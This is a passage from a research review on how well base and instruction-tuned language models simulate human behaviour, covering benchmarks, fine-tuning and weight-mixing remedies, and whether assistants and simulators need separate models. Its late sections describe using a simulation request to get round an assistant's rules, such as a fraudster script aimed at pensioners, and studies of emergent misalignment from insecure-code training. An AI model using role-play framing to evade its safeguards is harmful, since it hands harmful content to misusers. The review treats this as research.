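The models in SIMBENCH date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and the version Hu and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference has the same top score. Later studies suggest that newer models have not solved the problem. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested leading models on published social science experiments. They measured each experiment's effect as the difference between two conditions divided by the spread of answers within a condition. On this measure, the models' effects were off by an average of 1.3 to 3.9, depending on the model. A model can make such errors even if it gets both averages right, because too little variation within each condition inflates the effect, just as it inflates differences between groups in simulated surveys.

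That study was not designed to compare base models with tuned ones. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of one recent model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, when they played users asking an assistant for help with writing. The base model's behaviour was closer to real users' on all three measures. The study calls this result preliminary because it covers one pair and one task, but it agrees with what Binz and colleagues found for the same generation of models.

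Greater capability does not always help either. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* compared 12 tuned models on 30 tests of how ordinary people think and behave online. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 63.6 out of 100, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 58.5. Newer models were only slightly better than older ones. The steady improvement with model size in SIMBENCH may therefore depend on SIMBENCH's mix of questions.

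### Why the two comparisons disagree

Psych-201 and SIMBENCH differ most clearly in how the models answered. Binz and colleagues used token probabilities for every model in Psych-201, while Hu and colleagues used them only for base models in SIMBENCH. If Hu and colleagues had used them for every model, base models would probably have outperformed tuned models on SIMBENCH too. Grief-Albert and colleagues' survey study supports this, because base models were better at sampling answers and tuned models were usually better at estimating percentages.

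The measures also treat errors differently. Suppose 95 per cent of people press the correct key in a simple task. A base model might give that key an 80 per cent chance, and a tuned model might give it 99.9 per cent.

| Model's probability for the correct key | TVD from people | Average negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 0.35 |

Lower is better in both columns, so the confident model scores better on TVD but worse on log-likelihood, because it gave almost no probability to the responses of 5 per cent of people. Two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same predictions by using different measures. Since accuracy also fell in Psych-201, the choice of measure cannot explain the whole disagreement.

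The two also differ in their targets, which are individuals for Psych-201 and groups for SIMBENCH. The tasks diverge only once the model has information about the individual. Without it, the model's best prediction under log-likelihood is the group's true percentages. *When Synthetic Users Fail* shows how much harder the individual task is. On the US General Social Survey, models asked for a group's distribution came very close to it, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.01 to 0.02. When they predicted individuals from their traits, the best model did no better than simple statistical methods, such as a lookup table of how similar people had answered.

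In Psych-201, the information about each participant is their earlier behaviour. Someone who lost money on three gambles in a row may become cautious or may double the stake. Predicting their next response means continuing a pattern that includes habits, lapses and grudges, which is close to what base training rewards. A SIMBENCH question has no history, so a model can use only general knowledge about people. The same division appeared in Shapira and colleagues' games, where tuned models did better in the first round and base models did better in the later ones.

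Both studies tested Centaur, which allows a direct check. On Psych-201 it improved on its Llama base model, whereas instruction tuning made Llama models worse. On SIMBENCH it scored 8.5, better than the base model's 1.2 but about half the instruction-tuned version's 16.6. The ranking of specialised and general tuning thus reversed between the benchmarks, though the 16.6 again came from stated percentages and the other two scores from token probabilities. Researchers could run a cleaner test by scoring the same models both ways on the Moral Machine, a large online study of whom a self-driving car should spare, which both collections include.

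### Reading times

Reading experiments test a model's probabilities without giving it a question to answer or a person to play. People tend to slow down at words they did not expect. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its *surprisal*, −log₂ of the probability the model gave it, and test how much surprisal improves statistical predictions of people's reading times.

Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, did this for 26 models, seven of them tuned, using one collection of eye movements and one in which readers pressed a key to see each word. They also tried two measures of how uncertain the model was before it saw the word. The tuned model did better than its base version in 15 of the 34 combinations of tuned model, measure and collection, and worse in 19. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 mostly got worse, while the open Falcon models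 mostly improved. Binz and colleagues cite the study as evidence that base models predict reading times better, but these direct comparisons are almost even.

The evidence against tuning is less direct. Base models that are better at predicting the next word are worse at predicting reading times, probably because they can predict words that surprise human readers. The 125-million-parameter OPT scored 15.7 on the eye-movement data, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 8.2. Tuning usually makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so by this pattern it should have improved the fit to reading times. But in 32 of the 34 cases, the tuned model fitted reading times less well than would be expected of a base model that predicts text equally well.

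Kuribayashi and colleagues suspect RLHF in particular, because the Falcon models were tuned without it. But one of the GPT-3.5 models was also tuned only on examples, and it did worse than its base version on both collections. A small base model is a better choice for modelling readers than a large model, whether base or tuned.

### Opinion surveys with one method for both models

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B without the change of method that complicates SIMBENCH. They read token probabilities from both versions as the models answered survey questions for 22 groups of Americans. The chat version matched the groups' answers less well because it put most of its probability on a single option, often "A".

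The base version was still a poor simulator. Its average Wasserstein distance from the human answers on OpinionQA was 0.173, compared with 0.178 for a uniform guess and 0.031 for a fresh sample of real respondents. It also failed to adjust its answers properly to the group named in the prompt. When prompted to answer as people without a high school diploma, it did not reliably come closer to that group's real answers than when prompted to answer as graduates. Its advantage over the chat version seems to have come mostly from being less certain.

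Suh and colleagues then trained both the base and chat versions on the same 3,229 survey questions, with the human percentages as the target. Both improved greatly and learned to spread their answers, so uncertainty alone could no longer explain the difference between them. The chat version was still significantly worse on questions from a different survey organisation. Naous and colleagues found something similar when they trained simulated users from base and tuned versions of Llama 3. Assistant training seems to leave effects that later training on human data does not fully remove, at least in models of this size.

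### Conditions that favour each kind of model

The table combines these comparisons with the earlier results from games and surveys. The conditions often occur together, so the studies cannot always show which one caused the difference.

| What varies | Base models tend to do better | Tuned models tend to do better | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method of answering | Token probabilities or sampled answers | Percentages stated in words | Hu and colleagues; Grief-Albert and colleagues |
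| Target | One person's next response | A group's overall percentages | Binz and colleagues; Hu and colleagues |
| Earlier behaviour | A long record of choices or a repeated game | A single question or a first round | Binz and colleagues; Shapira and colleagues |
| Human disagreement | Answers spread widely (normalized entropy above about 0.8) | Most people agree | Hu and colleagues |
| Model size, when tuned models state percentages | Below about 10 billion parameters | Well above 10 billion parameters | Hu and colleagues |
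| Further training on survey answers | Starting point for the trained model | No advantage found | Suh and colleagues |

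## Prompting and fine-tuning methods that restore fidelity

Researchers often cannot switch to a base model, because many developers release only the tuned version. Switching would also leave some distortions in place. Some easy repairs to tuned models have already come up, such as asking for percentages, randomly varying the prompt and Verbalized Sampling. Other methods give the model more information about each person, convert its answers differently, train it on human data or change post-training itself.

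### Interviews and surveys in the prompt

A model given only a few demographic facts about a person has to infer most of what that person thinks. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested how much a fuller account helps. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours about their lives and their views on society. The same people answered surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five published experiments. They repeated these tasks two weeks later, which showed how consistent each person's responses were over time.

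In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 answers as each person. On the General Social Survey, it matched 60.4 per cent of people's answers when given only their demographic details. Giving everyone the sample's most common answer would have scored 59.3 per cent. Accuracy rose to 69.4 per cent with the interview, 69.3 per cent with the person's answers to other survey questions, and 72.8 per cent with both. People matched their own earlier answers 79.5 per cent of the time.

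The richer prompts also made the sample as a whole more realistic:

| Measure | Demographics only | Interview and surveys | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers (standard deviation relative to people's) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between pairs of questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
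| Hyper-rationality score in economic games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

Across eight measures, prompts containing both interviews and surveys closed a median of 53.5 per cent of the gap between simulations based only on demographics and real people. The simulated people also became less generic. With demographics only, their answers agreed 75 per cent with those of a model that knew nothing about the person and 61 per cent with the person's own. With the richer prompts, agreement was 64 per cent with the model's answers and 73 per cent with the person's.

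The richer prompts did not measurably reduce hyper-rationality. In the games, models given these prompts predicted people's choices no better than the sample average did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal people's values but not how they act when money is at stake.

Giving Peng and colleagues' digital twins more than 500 answers per person barely improved their accuracy. The difference may be because their 19 new studies covered varied subjects, whereas answers to one attitude survey are good evidence about answers to another. The interviews also contained the answers to about one question in ten, and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten, even after the researchers removed overlapping questions.

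A shorter interview might be enough. When the researchers randomly deleted 80 per cent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. However, random excerpts from a two-hour conversation probably cover more subjects than a 25-minute interview would.

### Turning written reactions into ratings

Sometimes the answer format causes much of the distortion. Companies often ask people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they are to buy a product. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to give these ratings as simulated customers. The models usually answered 3, while most real customers answered 4 or 5.

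Their alternative, *semantic similarity rating*, has the simulated customer write a short reaction, such as "I might try it if it were cheaper". A second model converts the reaction into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Software compares this embedding with those of five reference statements, one for each rating, and gives more probability to ratings whose statements are closer in meaning. A single reaction therefore produces a distribution over all five ratings.

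The test of the method used 57 surveys of personal care products with 9,300 human responses. Similarity was defined as 1 minus the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of human and simulated ratings, so 1 is a perfect match. For GPT-4o, similarity rose from 0.26 with direct ratings to 0.88 with the method. The method also ranked products better, raising the correlation between simulated and human average ratings from about 80 to 90 per cent of the highest value possible given the noise in the human data.

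A realistic distribution is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly every product had an average human rating close to 4. When the researchers removed all demographic details from Gemini's prompts, similarity reached 0.91, but the correlation fell from 92 to 50 per cent of the maximum, so the simulated ratings were a poor guide to which products people preferred. The conversion also spreads each reaction over several ratings, so it would add variety even if every simulated customer wrote the same sentence.

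The researchers work for PyMC Labs, a consultancy, and Colgate-Palmolive, which sells personal care products, so both employers have a commercial interest in cheaper consumer research. The study tested predictions of what people say they would buy, not what they bought.

### Training on people's choices

Prompts can only draw on what a model has already learned, whereas training on human data can change its predictions directly. UserLM-8b, for example, was trained on real users' messages. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to psychology experiments by training Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments. The model received each transcript in full, but the training loss counted only the tokens that recorded a participant's response. Training adjusted a set of added weights, equal in number to 0.15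 per cent of the model's original weights.

On new participants in familiar experiments, average negative log-likelihood fell from 0.58 to 0.44, which means the typical probability the model gave to a person's actual choice rose from about 56 to 64 per cent. Psychological models designed for the particular tasks had an average negative log-likelihood of 0.56.

The researchers then tested transfer to less familiar experiments. One replaced the spaceships in a known task with magic carpets, and the loss fell from 0.63 to 0.51. Another added a third option to a task that had always offered two, and the loss fell from 0.62 to 0.42. In logical reasoning, which the researchers had kept out of the training data, the loss fell from 1.92 to 1.65.

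These tests gave the model each participant's real earlier choices. In a simulation, the model has to continue from its own choices, so errors can accumulate. Binz and colleagues ran Centaur this way on a task that separates two strategies for learning from rewards. As in the human sample, some simulated participants used one strategy, some used the other, and some mixed the two. Centaur's scores on general machine learning benchmarks stayed stable, so this training did not obviously harm the model's other abilities.

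Critics dispute how far Centaur's success extends. Wang and colleagues cite two studies in which it departed systematically from human moral judgments and from behaviour in other experiments. In *Architecture-Sensitive Supervised Fine-Tuning for Screen-Conditioned Action Prediction*, Bissa, Vyas and Jain (2026) summarise Namazova and colleagues' argument that good aggregate performance does not make Centaur a faithful substitute for individual participants. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that researchers must examine the training data closely before interpreting such results. For example, a new cover story is a much easier test than a new subject.

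### Training on a population's answers

To simulate a survey, a model needs to learn how a group's answers split. Suh and colleagues trained the survey models described in the previous section on SubPOP, their dataset of survey questions and each group's answers. The training minimizes the forward KL divergence, KL(people ‖ model). If people split 60/30/10 on the bus lanes and the model predicts 90/8/2, the loss is 0.31. It falls to zero only when the model also predicts 60/30/10.

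The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from people's answers before and after training. Each untrained model was given the prompt that worked best for it. The OpinionQA questions cover topics absent from the training data, and the General Social Survey comes from a different organisation.

| Model | OpinionQA, before | After | General Social Survey, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
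| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | – | 0.208 | – |
| Fresh human sample | 0.031 | – | 0.033 | – |

The trained models transferred well to new questions but were still about three times as far from the truth as a fresh human sample. They also became more responsive to the group named in the prompt. Llama 2 7B improved about as much for age groups, which the training data did not include, as for the groups it had trained on. After training on only two levels of education, it reproduced the tendency of people with similar education to give similar answers.

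More data would help, but with diminishing returns. A quarter of the training questions produced 72 to 78 per cent of the improvement. Because SubPOP treats each question separately, a model trained on it does not learn which answers tend to come from the same person.

Training on individual answers can also teach a model the right proportions, because the group's true percentages minimize the model's average loss. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested this on four small tuned models and three large surveys. They divided the probability that two independent model answers to a question match by the probability that two people's answers match. In the bus lane example, two people agree with probability 0.46 and two answers from the 90/8/2 model agree with probability 0.82, so the ratio is 1.8. A ratio above 1 means the model's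 answers vary too little, and a ratio below 1 means they vary too much.

Three of the models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started near 1, but a small amount of training made it worse, raising its ratio to 2.2 on the General Social Survey. With more than about 3,000 training examples, every model's median ratio was within 10 per cent of 1 on every survey. In a separate test on programming solutions, two models started with too much variety and two with too little, and training moved all four towards the human level.

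Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the difference between the model's and people's matching probabilities cannot exceed the square root of KL(people ‖ model). A model that learns the distribution closely must therefore have nearly the right amount of variety. However, a model can have the right amount of variety without learning the distribution, because the ratio, like response entropy, ignores which answers are common. The improvement also appeared when they compared the models with respondents held out of training, though new respondents are an easier test than new questions.

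### Small samples and resistant models

A researcher running a new study may have only a pilot sample for fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data from 30 of the 929 participants in their attack experiment, all from one of its eight conditions. The number of different combinations of beliefs in the simulated sample rose from 19 to 374, compared with 340 in the human sample. The distance between simulated and human belief distributions fell by at least half in every ethnic group, but balancing the training sample by ethnicity did not reliably improve the simulation of minorities.

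Training on a quarter of the participants in every condition also restored the link between beliefs and actions. Simulated attackers then chose the target they thought most likely to be protected only about 24 per cent of the time, close to the human rate. Yet none of the fine-tuned models reliably reproduced the original study's regression coefficients, which measure how the experimental conditions and other variables affected people's responses, so a researcher could still draw the wrong conclusion from simulated data that looked much more human.

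Fine-tuning restores more fidelity when the model also has detailed information about each person. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the questions it would have to predict. With only demographics as input, it reached 62.2 per cent accuracy and closed a median of 28 per cent of the distortion gaps. With interviews and surveys, it reached 75.2 per cent and closed 69.3 per cent. It still failed on the economic games, where it gave nearly everyone the same answer and overstated their generosity. Gradient-boosted decision trees, a conventional statistical method, reached 72.6 per cent from demographics and survey answers alone, so a language model may add little where a researcher already has many people's answers to the same question.

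Some tuned models may also be hard to retrain. Bissa and colleagues trained two models to write the reasons people gave for their actions while using apps and online shops. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.783 on a measure of similarity in meaning. Gemma 4 26B, a larger model tuned for reasoning, scored 0.441 after the same training, below two leading models without it. In 4 per cent of cases, it wrote drafts and never reached an answer. The researchers suspect its reasoning training was harder to displace, but the two models also differ in size and architecture. The data belong to the researchers' start-up and are not public.

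### Post-training for whole distributions

Developers could also avoid some of the damage by changing post-training. Sorensen and colleagues propose *Spectrum Tuning*, which trains a base model on more than 40 data sources that allow many valid answers, including surveys, personal preferences and random draws. Each training sequence describes the task and then gives several answers from the same person or distribution, in random order. Only the answers count toward the loss.

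Before the first answer, the model has only the description, so its best prediction spreads probability over all the answers that fit, in proportion to how likely each one is. Each answer is then evidence about the person or distribution, and the model has to use it to adjust its next prediction. Ordinary instruction tuning usually shows the model a single good response, which teaches neither skill.

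On seven datasets from sources outside the training data, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target was 0.083 for the base models, 0.228 for their ordinary tuned versions and 0.069 after Spectrum Tuning. Of 21 comparisons with the base models, Spectrum Tuning did better in ten, tied in ten and did worse in one. The models tuned this way also put more than 90 per cent of their probability on valid answers, compared with about 50 per cent for the base models.

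Models trained this way are weaker assistants. On general benchmarks, they performed about as well as their base versions and generally worse than the ordinary tuned versions. They often ignored exact instructions such as "in five words". Models trained from an already tuned version instead of a base version matched the target distributions equally well on average but were somewhat worse at adapting to examples.

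*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that aims to preserve the base model's variety along with the assistant's abilities. The method separates what a response is about from how the model writes it. During base training, short tags before each passage describe its content, such as its topic, people and location. During instruction tuning, each example response also comes with tags, but the loss excludes them, so training changes which subjects the model chooses much less than how it writes about them. When answering a user, the model generates tags first and then a response that fits them.

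The researchers tested this by having models write stories, then measuring the entropy of features such as setting and genre. For the largest model, with 2.5 billion parameters, entropy was 8.56 before instruction tuning, 6.88 after ordinary tuning and 8.30 after tuning with the new method, which therefore avoided about 85 per cent of the loss. Average accuracy on general benchmarks was 62.3 per cent with the new method and 62.4 per cent with ordinary tuning.

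Developers cannot easily add this method to an existing model, because most of the benefit disappeared when the tags were missing from base training. Springer and colleagues did not test preference training or surveys.

### Mixing base and tuned weights

Another approach needs no training and much less compute. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, mix the weights of a base model and its tuned version. The tuned model's share, λ, runs from 0 to 1. Jang and colleagues had moved weights along a similar path to show that tuning causes collapse, while Hu and colleagues look for a useful point on it. Their main results use a variant that follows a curve between the two models instead of a straight line.

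The table shows the effect on Gemma 3 12B. *Calibration error* is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, so a model that is 90 per cent confident but right half the time has an error of 0.4. The accuracy and calibration figures come from MMLU-Pro. The instruction score comes from tests of whether the model meets exact requirements, and the safety score comes from a test of toxic content, with higher scores being safer.

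| Tuned share (λ) | Accuracy | Calibration error | Instructions followed | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 (tuned) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

An equal mix was more accurate than either parent model and halved the tuned model's calibration error, but it followed far fewer instructions and lost essentially all the safety gain. At λ = 0.9, the model still followed instructions well but lost about two thirds of the safety gain. That loss may be acceptable in a private research simulation but would be a serious problem in a public assistant.

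The benefit for simulation was small. On SIMBENCH, the best mix scored 20.4, compared with 18.2 for the tuned model and 7.7 for the base model. The gain on new data is likely to be somewhat smaller, because the best mix was chosen after seeing the scores.

### Matching the method to the distortion

| Method | Distortion repaired | Distortion left | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews and surveys in the prompt | Generic answers, low variety, overly consistent attitudes (each in part) | Hyper-rationality in economic games | A long self-report from each person |
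| Semantic similarity rating | Ratings clustered in the middle of the scale | Exaggerated differences between products | Reference statements for each scale |
| Training on experiment transcripts (Centaur) | Poor prediction of a participant's next choice | Departures from human moral judgments | Every choice from many experiments |
| Training on group percentages (SubPOP) | Narrow answers, weak response to the group named | Unrealistic links between one person's answers | Thousands of questions with results by group |
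| Training on individual survey answers | Too little variety; too much in programming tests | Possible errors in which answers are common | About 3,000 answers |
| Training on a pilot sample | Uniform beliefs, actions that contradict beliefs | Wrong regression coefficients | 30 to about 230 participants in the same study |
| Spectrum Tuning | Narrow distributions, poor adaptation to examples | Weak instruction following | More than 40 varied datasets |
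| Annotated base training | Sameness in stories and open-ended replies | Proportions of survey answers (untested) | Tags throughout the base training text |
| Mixing weights | Overconfidence (in part) | Most errors in group percentages | Both sets of weights, no new data |

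## Whether an assistant and a simulator need separate models

Some of the repairs described in the previous section, including Spectrum Tuning and mixing weights, made the model a worse assistant. If this trade-off is unavoidable, assistants and simulators need separate models. If it results only from how developers train assistants today, one model might serve as both.

### The argument for separate models

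Kang argues that simulating users is a different modelling problem from building an assistant, and that base models are the right starting point. The argument has three premises:

1. A simulator should reproduce the distribution of what people would write in a given context.
2. Base training aims at that distribution, while post-training shifts probability towards replies that judges prefer.
3. These targets differ, so training towards the second moves a model away from the first.

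On this view, a tuned model told to act as a user writes what an assistant thinks a user ought to say.

If a model matched human writing perfectly, people's replies and its own would be equally predictable to it on average. On Reddit conversations, the tuned Qwen3 14B had a perplexity of 3.3 on its own replies and 86 on real ones. The base version's perplexities were much closer, at 21 and 13, although its own replies were less predictable to it than people's. Kang also used MAUVE, which measures the overlap between two collections of text on a scale from 0 to 1. Base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on three collections of conversations, and tuned models scored substantially lower.

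The third premise is weak because it assumes that the context stays the same. A model asked about the bus lanes cannot both give a balanced summary every time and reproduce the public's 60/30/10 split. But the user can specify in the prompt which of these they want, and a language model can learn a different distribution for each prompt. The two jobs need different outputs, but this doesn't show that they need different weights.

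Kang's two recommendations can also be followed separately, since a dedicated simulator need not start from a base model. *Flipping the Dialogue* found a base model to be a better starting point for UserLM-8b, but other dedicated simulators have started from tuned models and still beaten prompted assistants. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026), fine-tuned models with 3 and 8 billion parameters imitated students better on most measures than much larger prompted models, even when the prompt included a "cheat sheet". The prompted models were better at matching whether the student's answer was correct, but mainly because they nearly always answered correctly, as most of the students did.

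By late 2026, researchers had several dedicated simulators. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) introduces UserLM-2.0 and compares it with four others, as well as with assistants prompted to act as users, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. One of the four, HumanLM, was trained with reinforcement learning to match users' goals, opinions and emotions, so post-training methods can also be used to build simulators.

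### The argument for one model

The argument against separate models assumes that tuning leaves most of a base model's knowledge of people intact. In SIMBENCH, Hu and colleagues found that large tuned models can describe populations fairly well. If an instruction could switch such a model from helping to simulating, no second model would be needed. Binz and colleagues, whose results favour base models, do not think post-training must reduce fidelity. They point to Centaur, which further training made more human-like, and call for methods that keep both the base model's fidelity and the assistant's usefulness.

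A simulator needs both knowledge and the ability to apply it to a particular person. Sorensen and colleagues measured the two separately. On ordinary tests of knowledge and skill, instruction tuning significantly raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. On tasks where the model had to adapt to examples from one person or one unfamiliar distribution, tuning lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of those seven involved predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what assistant training teaches. The tuned models seem to keep making their default predictions even when the examples in the prompt support different ones.

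There is some evidence that tuned models have an internal switch between acting as an assistant and simulating. *Many Are My Names* identifies what it calls Immersive Simulation Mode in Gemma 3 4B, a small tuned model. One internal feature linked to this mode was active in 7.7 per cent of ordinary assistant conversations, but in at least 90 per cent of conversations where the model played a character or wrote a story on request. Suppressing the mode's features made the model sound like an assistant trying to play a part.

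However, the switch does not remove all of the assistant's habits. When the model played a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog, a feature that makes it validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5 per cent of conversations with each character. A janitor who comforts everyone is a poor simulation of real janitors, so a useful switch would have to remove the assistant's habits as well as add the character's.

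A model could be deliberately trained to switch between assistant and simulator. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) fine-tuned models with between 135 million and about 1 billion parameters to play either side of a conversation between a customer and an assistant. It turned each conversation into training examples for both roles, gave each role its own system prompt, and computed the loss only on that role's messages. Swapping the prompt after every message lets one model produce a whole conversation. Imitating the assistant's side of recorded conversations is a much narrower job than being a general assistant, but the same method could in principle work for a general assistant too.

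### Using both models together

A compromise is to run two models together. In Kang's *tandem models*, a base model generates several replies and a tuned model selects one without rewriting it, so the wording remains the base model's. The tuned model can reject off-topic replies, a common fault of base models.

Kang tested this on conversations about booking hotels, trains and other services, labelling each message by its function, such as giving information or making a request. The test compared how often each sequence of three functions occurred in real and simulated conversations, using a divergence that is 0 for identical distributions. The tandem scored 0.28, compared with about 0.33 for the base models on their own and between 0.32 and 0.39 for the tuned models. The tandem's replies were nearly as varied as a base model's.

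When a tuned model chooses among replies written by a base model, its choices could still bring back the assistant's preferences. Suppose people and the base model both reply rudely 20 per cent of the time, and the tuned model picks a polite reply whenever it can. With three candidates, it picks a rude reply only when all three are rude, which happens 0.8 per cent of the time. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* suggests a better rule for a related problem, in which simulated people know too much. The tuned model would estimate the probability that the simulated person knows a fact, and use that probability as the chance of accepting a reply that relies on the fact. Applied to rudeness, this rule would preserve the right proportion of rude replies if the tuned model's estimates were accurate.

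### What each side would have to demonstrate

Most existing comparisons test a base model or a dedicated simulator against an assistant trained for a different job. They show that current assistants are poor simulators, which supporters of either approach can accept. A fairer test would train three models from one base model: an assistant, a simulator, and a joint model that learns from both sets of data, with a marker for each job. The results would support separate models only if the joint model did clearly worse than one of the specialists, given equal size and computing power, and remained worse as the models grew. They would support a single model only if the joint model matched both specialists.

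The joint model would have to be accurate in its sampled replies as well as in the percentages it states, because tuned models can already describe distributions they cannot sample from. It would also have to stay in character through long conversations, portray people whose attitudes assistants avoid expressing, and still pass the assistant's safety tests afterwards. The most practical measure for simulated users, from Suh and colleagues, is whether real people prefer an assistant trained with one simulator over an assistant trained with another.

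Spectrum Tuning does not settle whether one model can be both an assistant and a simulator. Its training data contained no ordinary chat, so the resulting models may follow instructions poorly only because they never learned to be assistants. Weight mixing is poor evidence too, since averaging the weights of two trained models is a crude substitute for training one model to do both jobs.

### Whether role-play changes the assistant

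A faithful simulator of the public has to produce lies, prejudice and mistakes, which developers train assistants to avoid. If one model did both jobs, users could get around the assistant's rules by asking for a simulation. Someone who wanted a script for defrauding pensioners could ask the model to simulate a fraudster talking to a pensioner. Yi and colleagues found that a model's rank as a chatbot poorly predicted how well it played villains, so building a better chatbot does not seem to produce a better role-player.

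Playing such parts might also change how the model behaves as itself. The evidence so far suggests that prompting a model to play a role is much safer than training it to. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures and period characters who held beliefs now known to be false, such as Darwin's belief that light travels through an ether. They used a *truth probe*, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

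Prompting made the model adopt the character's identity every time but changed the probe's readings little. The table shows the results of three kinds of training. The first two rows concern the characters' false beliefs. The last concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. The probe figure in that row was measured on false statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities.

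| Training | Rise in the probe's score for false statements | False claims defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| 300 answers written in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Deeper character training, including DPO | 0.12 | 62% |
| Harmful examples (emergent misalignment) | 0.28 | 56% |

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds in context. They also kept the character's prompt when they tested the first two kinds of trained model. The results therefore show how deeply training instilled the character, but not whether it also changed the ordinary assistant when the prompt was removed.

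In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned four large models on insecure computer code, with secure code as a harmless control. Each model then answered a moral questionnaire as 100 different personas. Insecure code made all four models behave worse as assistants and made their personas cruder. The share of GPT-4o's answers at the two ends of the scale rose from 19 to 73 per cent. The assistant and its characters evidently depend on some of the same parts of the model, so a developer who trained an assistant on raw human hostility could damage both.

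In the harmless control, GPT-4o was trained on secure code and behaved as well as before, but 48 per cent of its persona answers were now at the ends of the scale. A routine update to an assistant could therefore spoil a simulation that researchers had already checked against real people, without visibly changing how the assistant behaves. Researchers could avoid this by using a separate simulator and leaving it fixed when the assistant is updated.

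Neither experiment rules out safe joint training. Training on insecure code does much less harm when the prompts openly ask for insecure code, as the persona selection model would predict, so training on text clearly labelled as another person's words may not change how the assistant behaves. But the two modes are not fully separate. In *Many Are My Names*, one feature of the immersive mode appeared in 23 per cent of one group of messages expressing stress, although nobody had asked for role-play. The assistant sometimes answered with stage directions. Gemma entered the mode immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B entered it gradually over several turns.

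### Misuse and access

Better simulators would also help people who want to manipulate others. A political campaign or a fraudster could try thousands of messages on simulated pensioners and send real pensioners only the ones that worked best. Hu and colleagues warn of dual use in general terms, but researchers know much less about this danger than about fidelity. The modest SIMBENCH scores are only slightly reassuring, because a manipulator needs just a rough ranking of messages and can test the top few on real people. In the study of purchase intent, simulated customers already ranked products fairly well.

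Impersonating someone requires information about them, but perhaps not much. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* reports that short samples of a person's conversation are enough to give a base model that person's persona, without a long life story. It measures how closely the simulated text resembles human conversation, which is an easier test than deceiving the person's family.

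Access rules can do little about models that anyone can already download, including several base models and UserLM-8b, but they could govern hosted services and stronger future models. Kang recommends content filters and a safety review before any base-model simulator reaches the public. Filters would remove some material that researchers need, such as realistic abuse for a study of online moderation. It would be sensible to give vetted teams unfiltered output in closed settings, where it reaches only researchers or other models, and to limit public services to filtered text or group percentages. Percentages are of little use for impersonation, but they would still help someone choose between persuasive messages.

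### Getting and using a base model

Even a researcher convinced by Kang's argument may have no suitable base model. Leading developers rarely offer base versions of their strongest models. Anthropic's researchers could run the coin-flip test on the base version of a Claude model, but outsiders cannot repeat it. Some developers of open models, such as Qwen's, have also stopped releasing their largest base models, although Olmo 3 is an exception. Kang's comparisons included no models above 24 billion parameters. Researchers often have to choose between a small or old base model and a large, recent tuned one, and the earlier comparisons give no general rule for choosing.

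Base models also take more care to use. They need a prompt written as a document, and they can lose track of what the simulated person wanted over a long conversation. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* recommends that if a simulated nurse mentions a husband, the researcher should add him to the text that precedes every later question, because a fresh run from the original description may produce a different family. It also recommends moving the story forward and asking what she did, rather than asking what she will do, because people's stated intentions are a poor guide to their actions.

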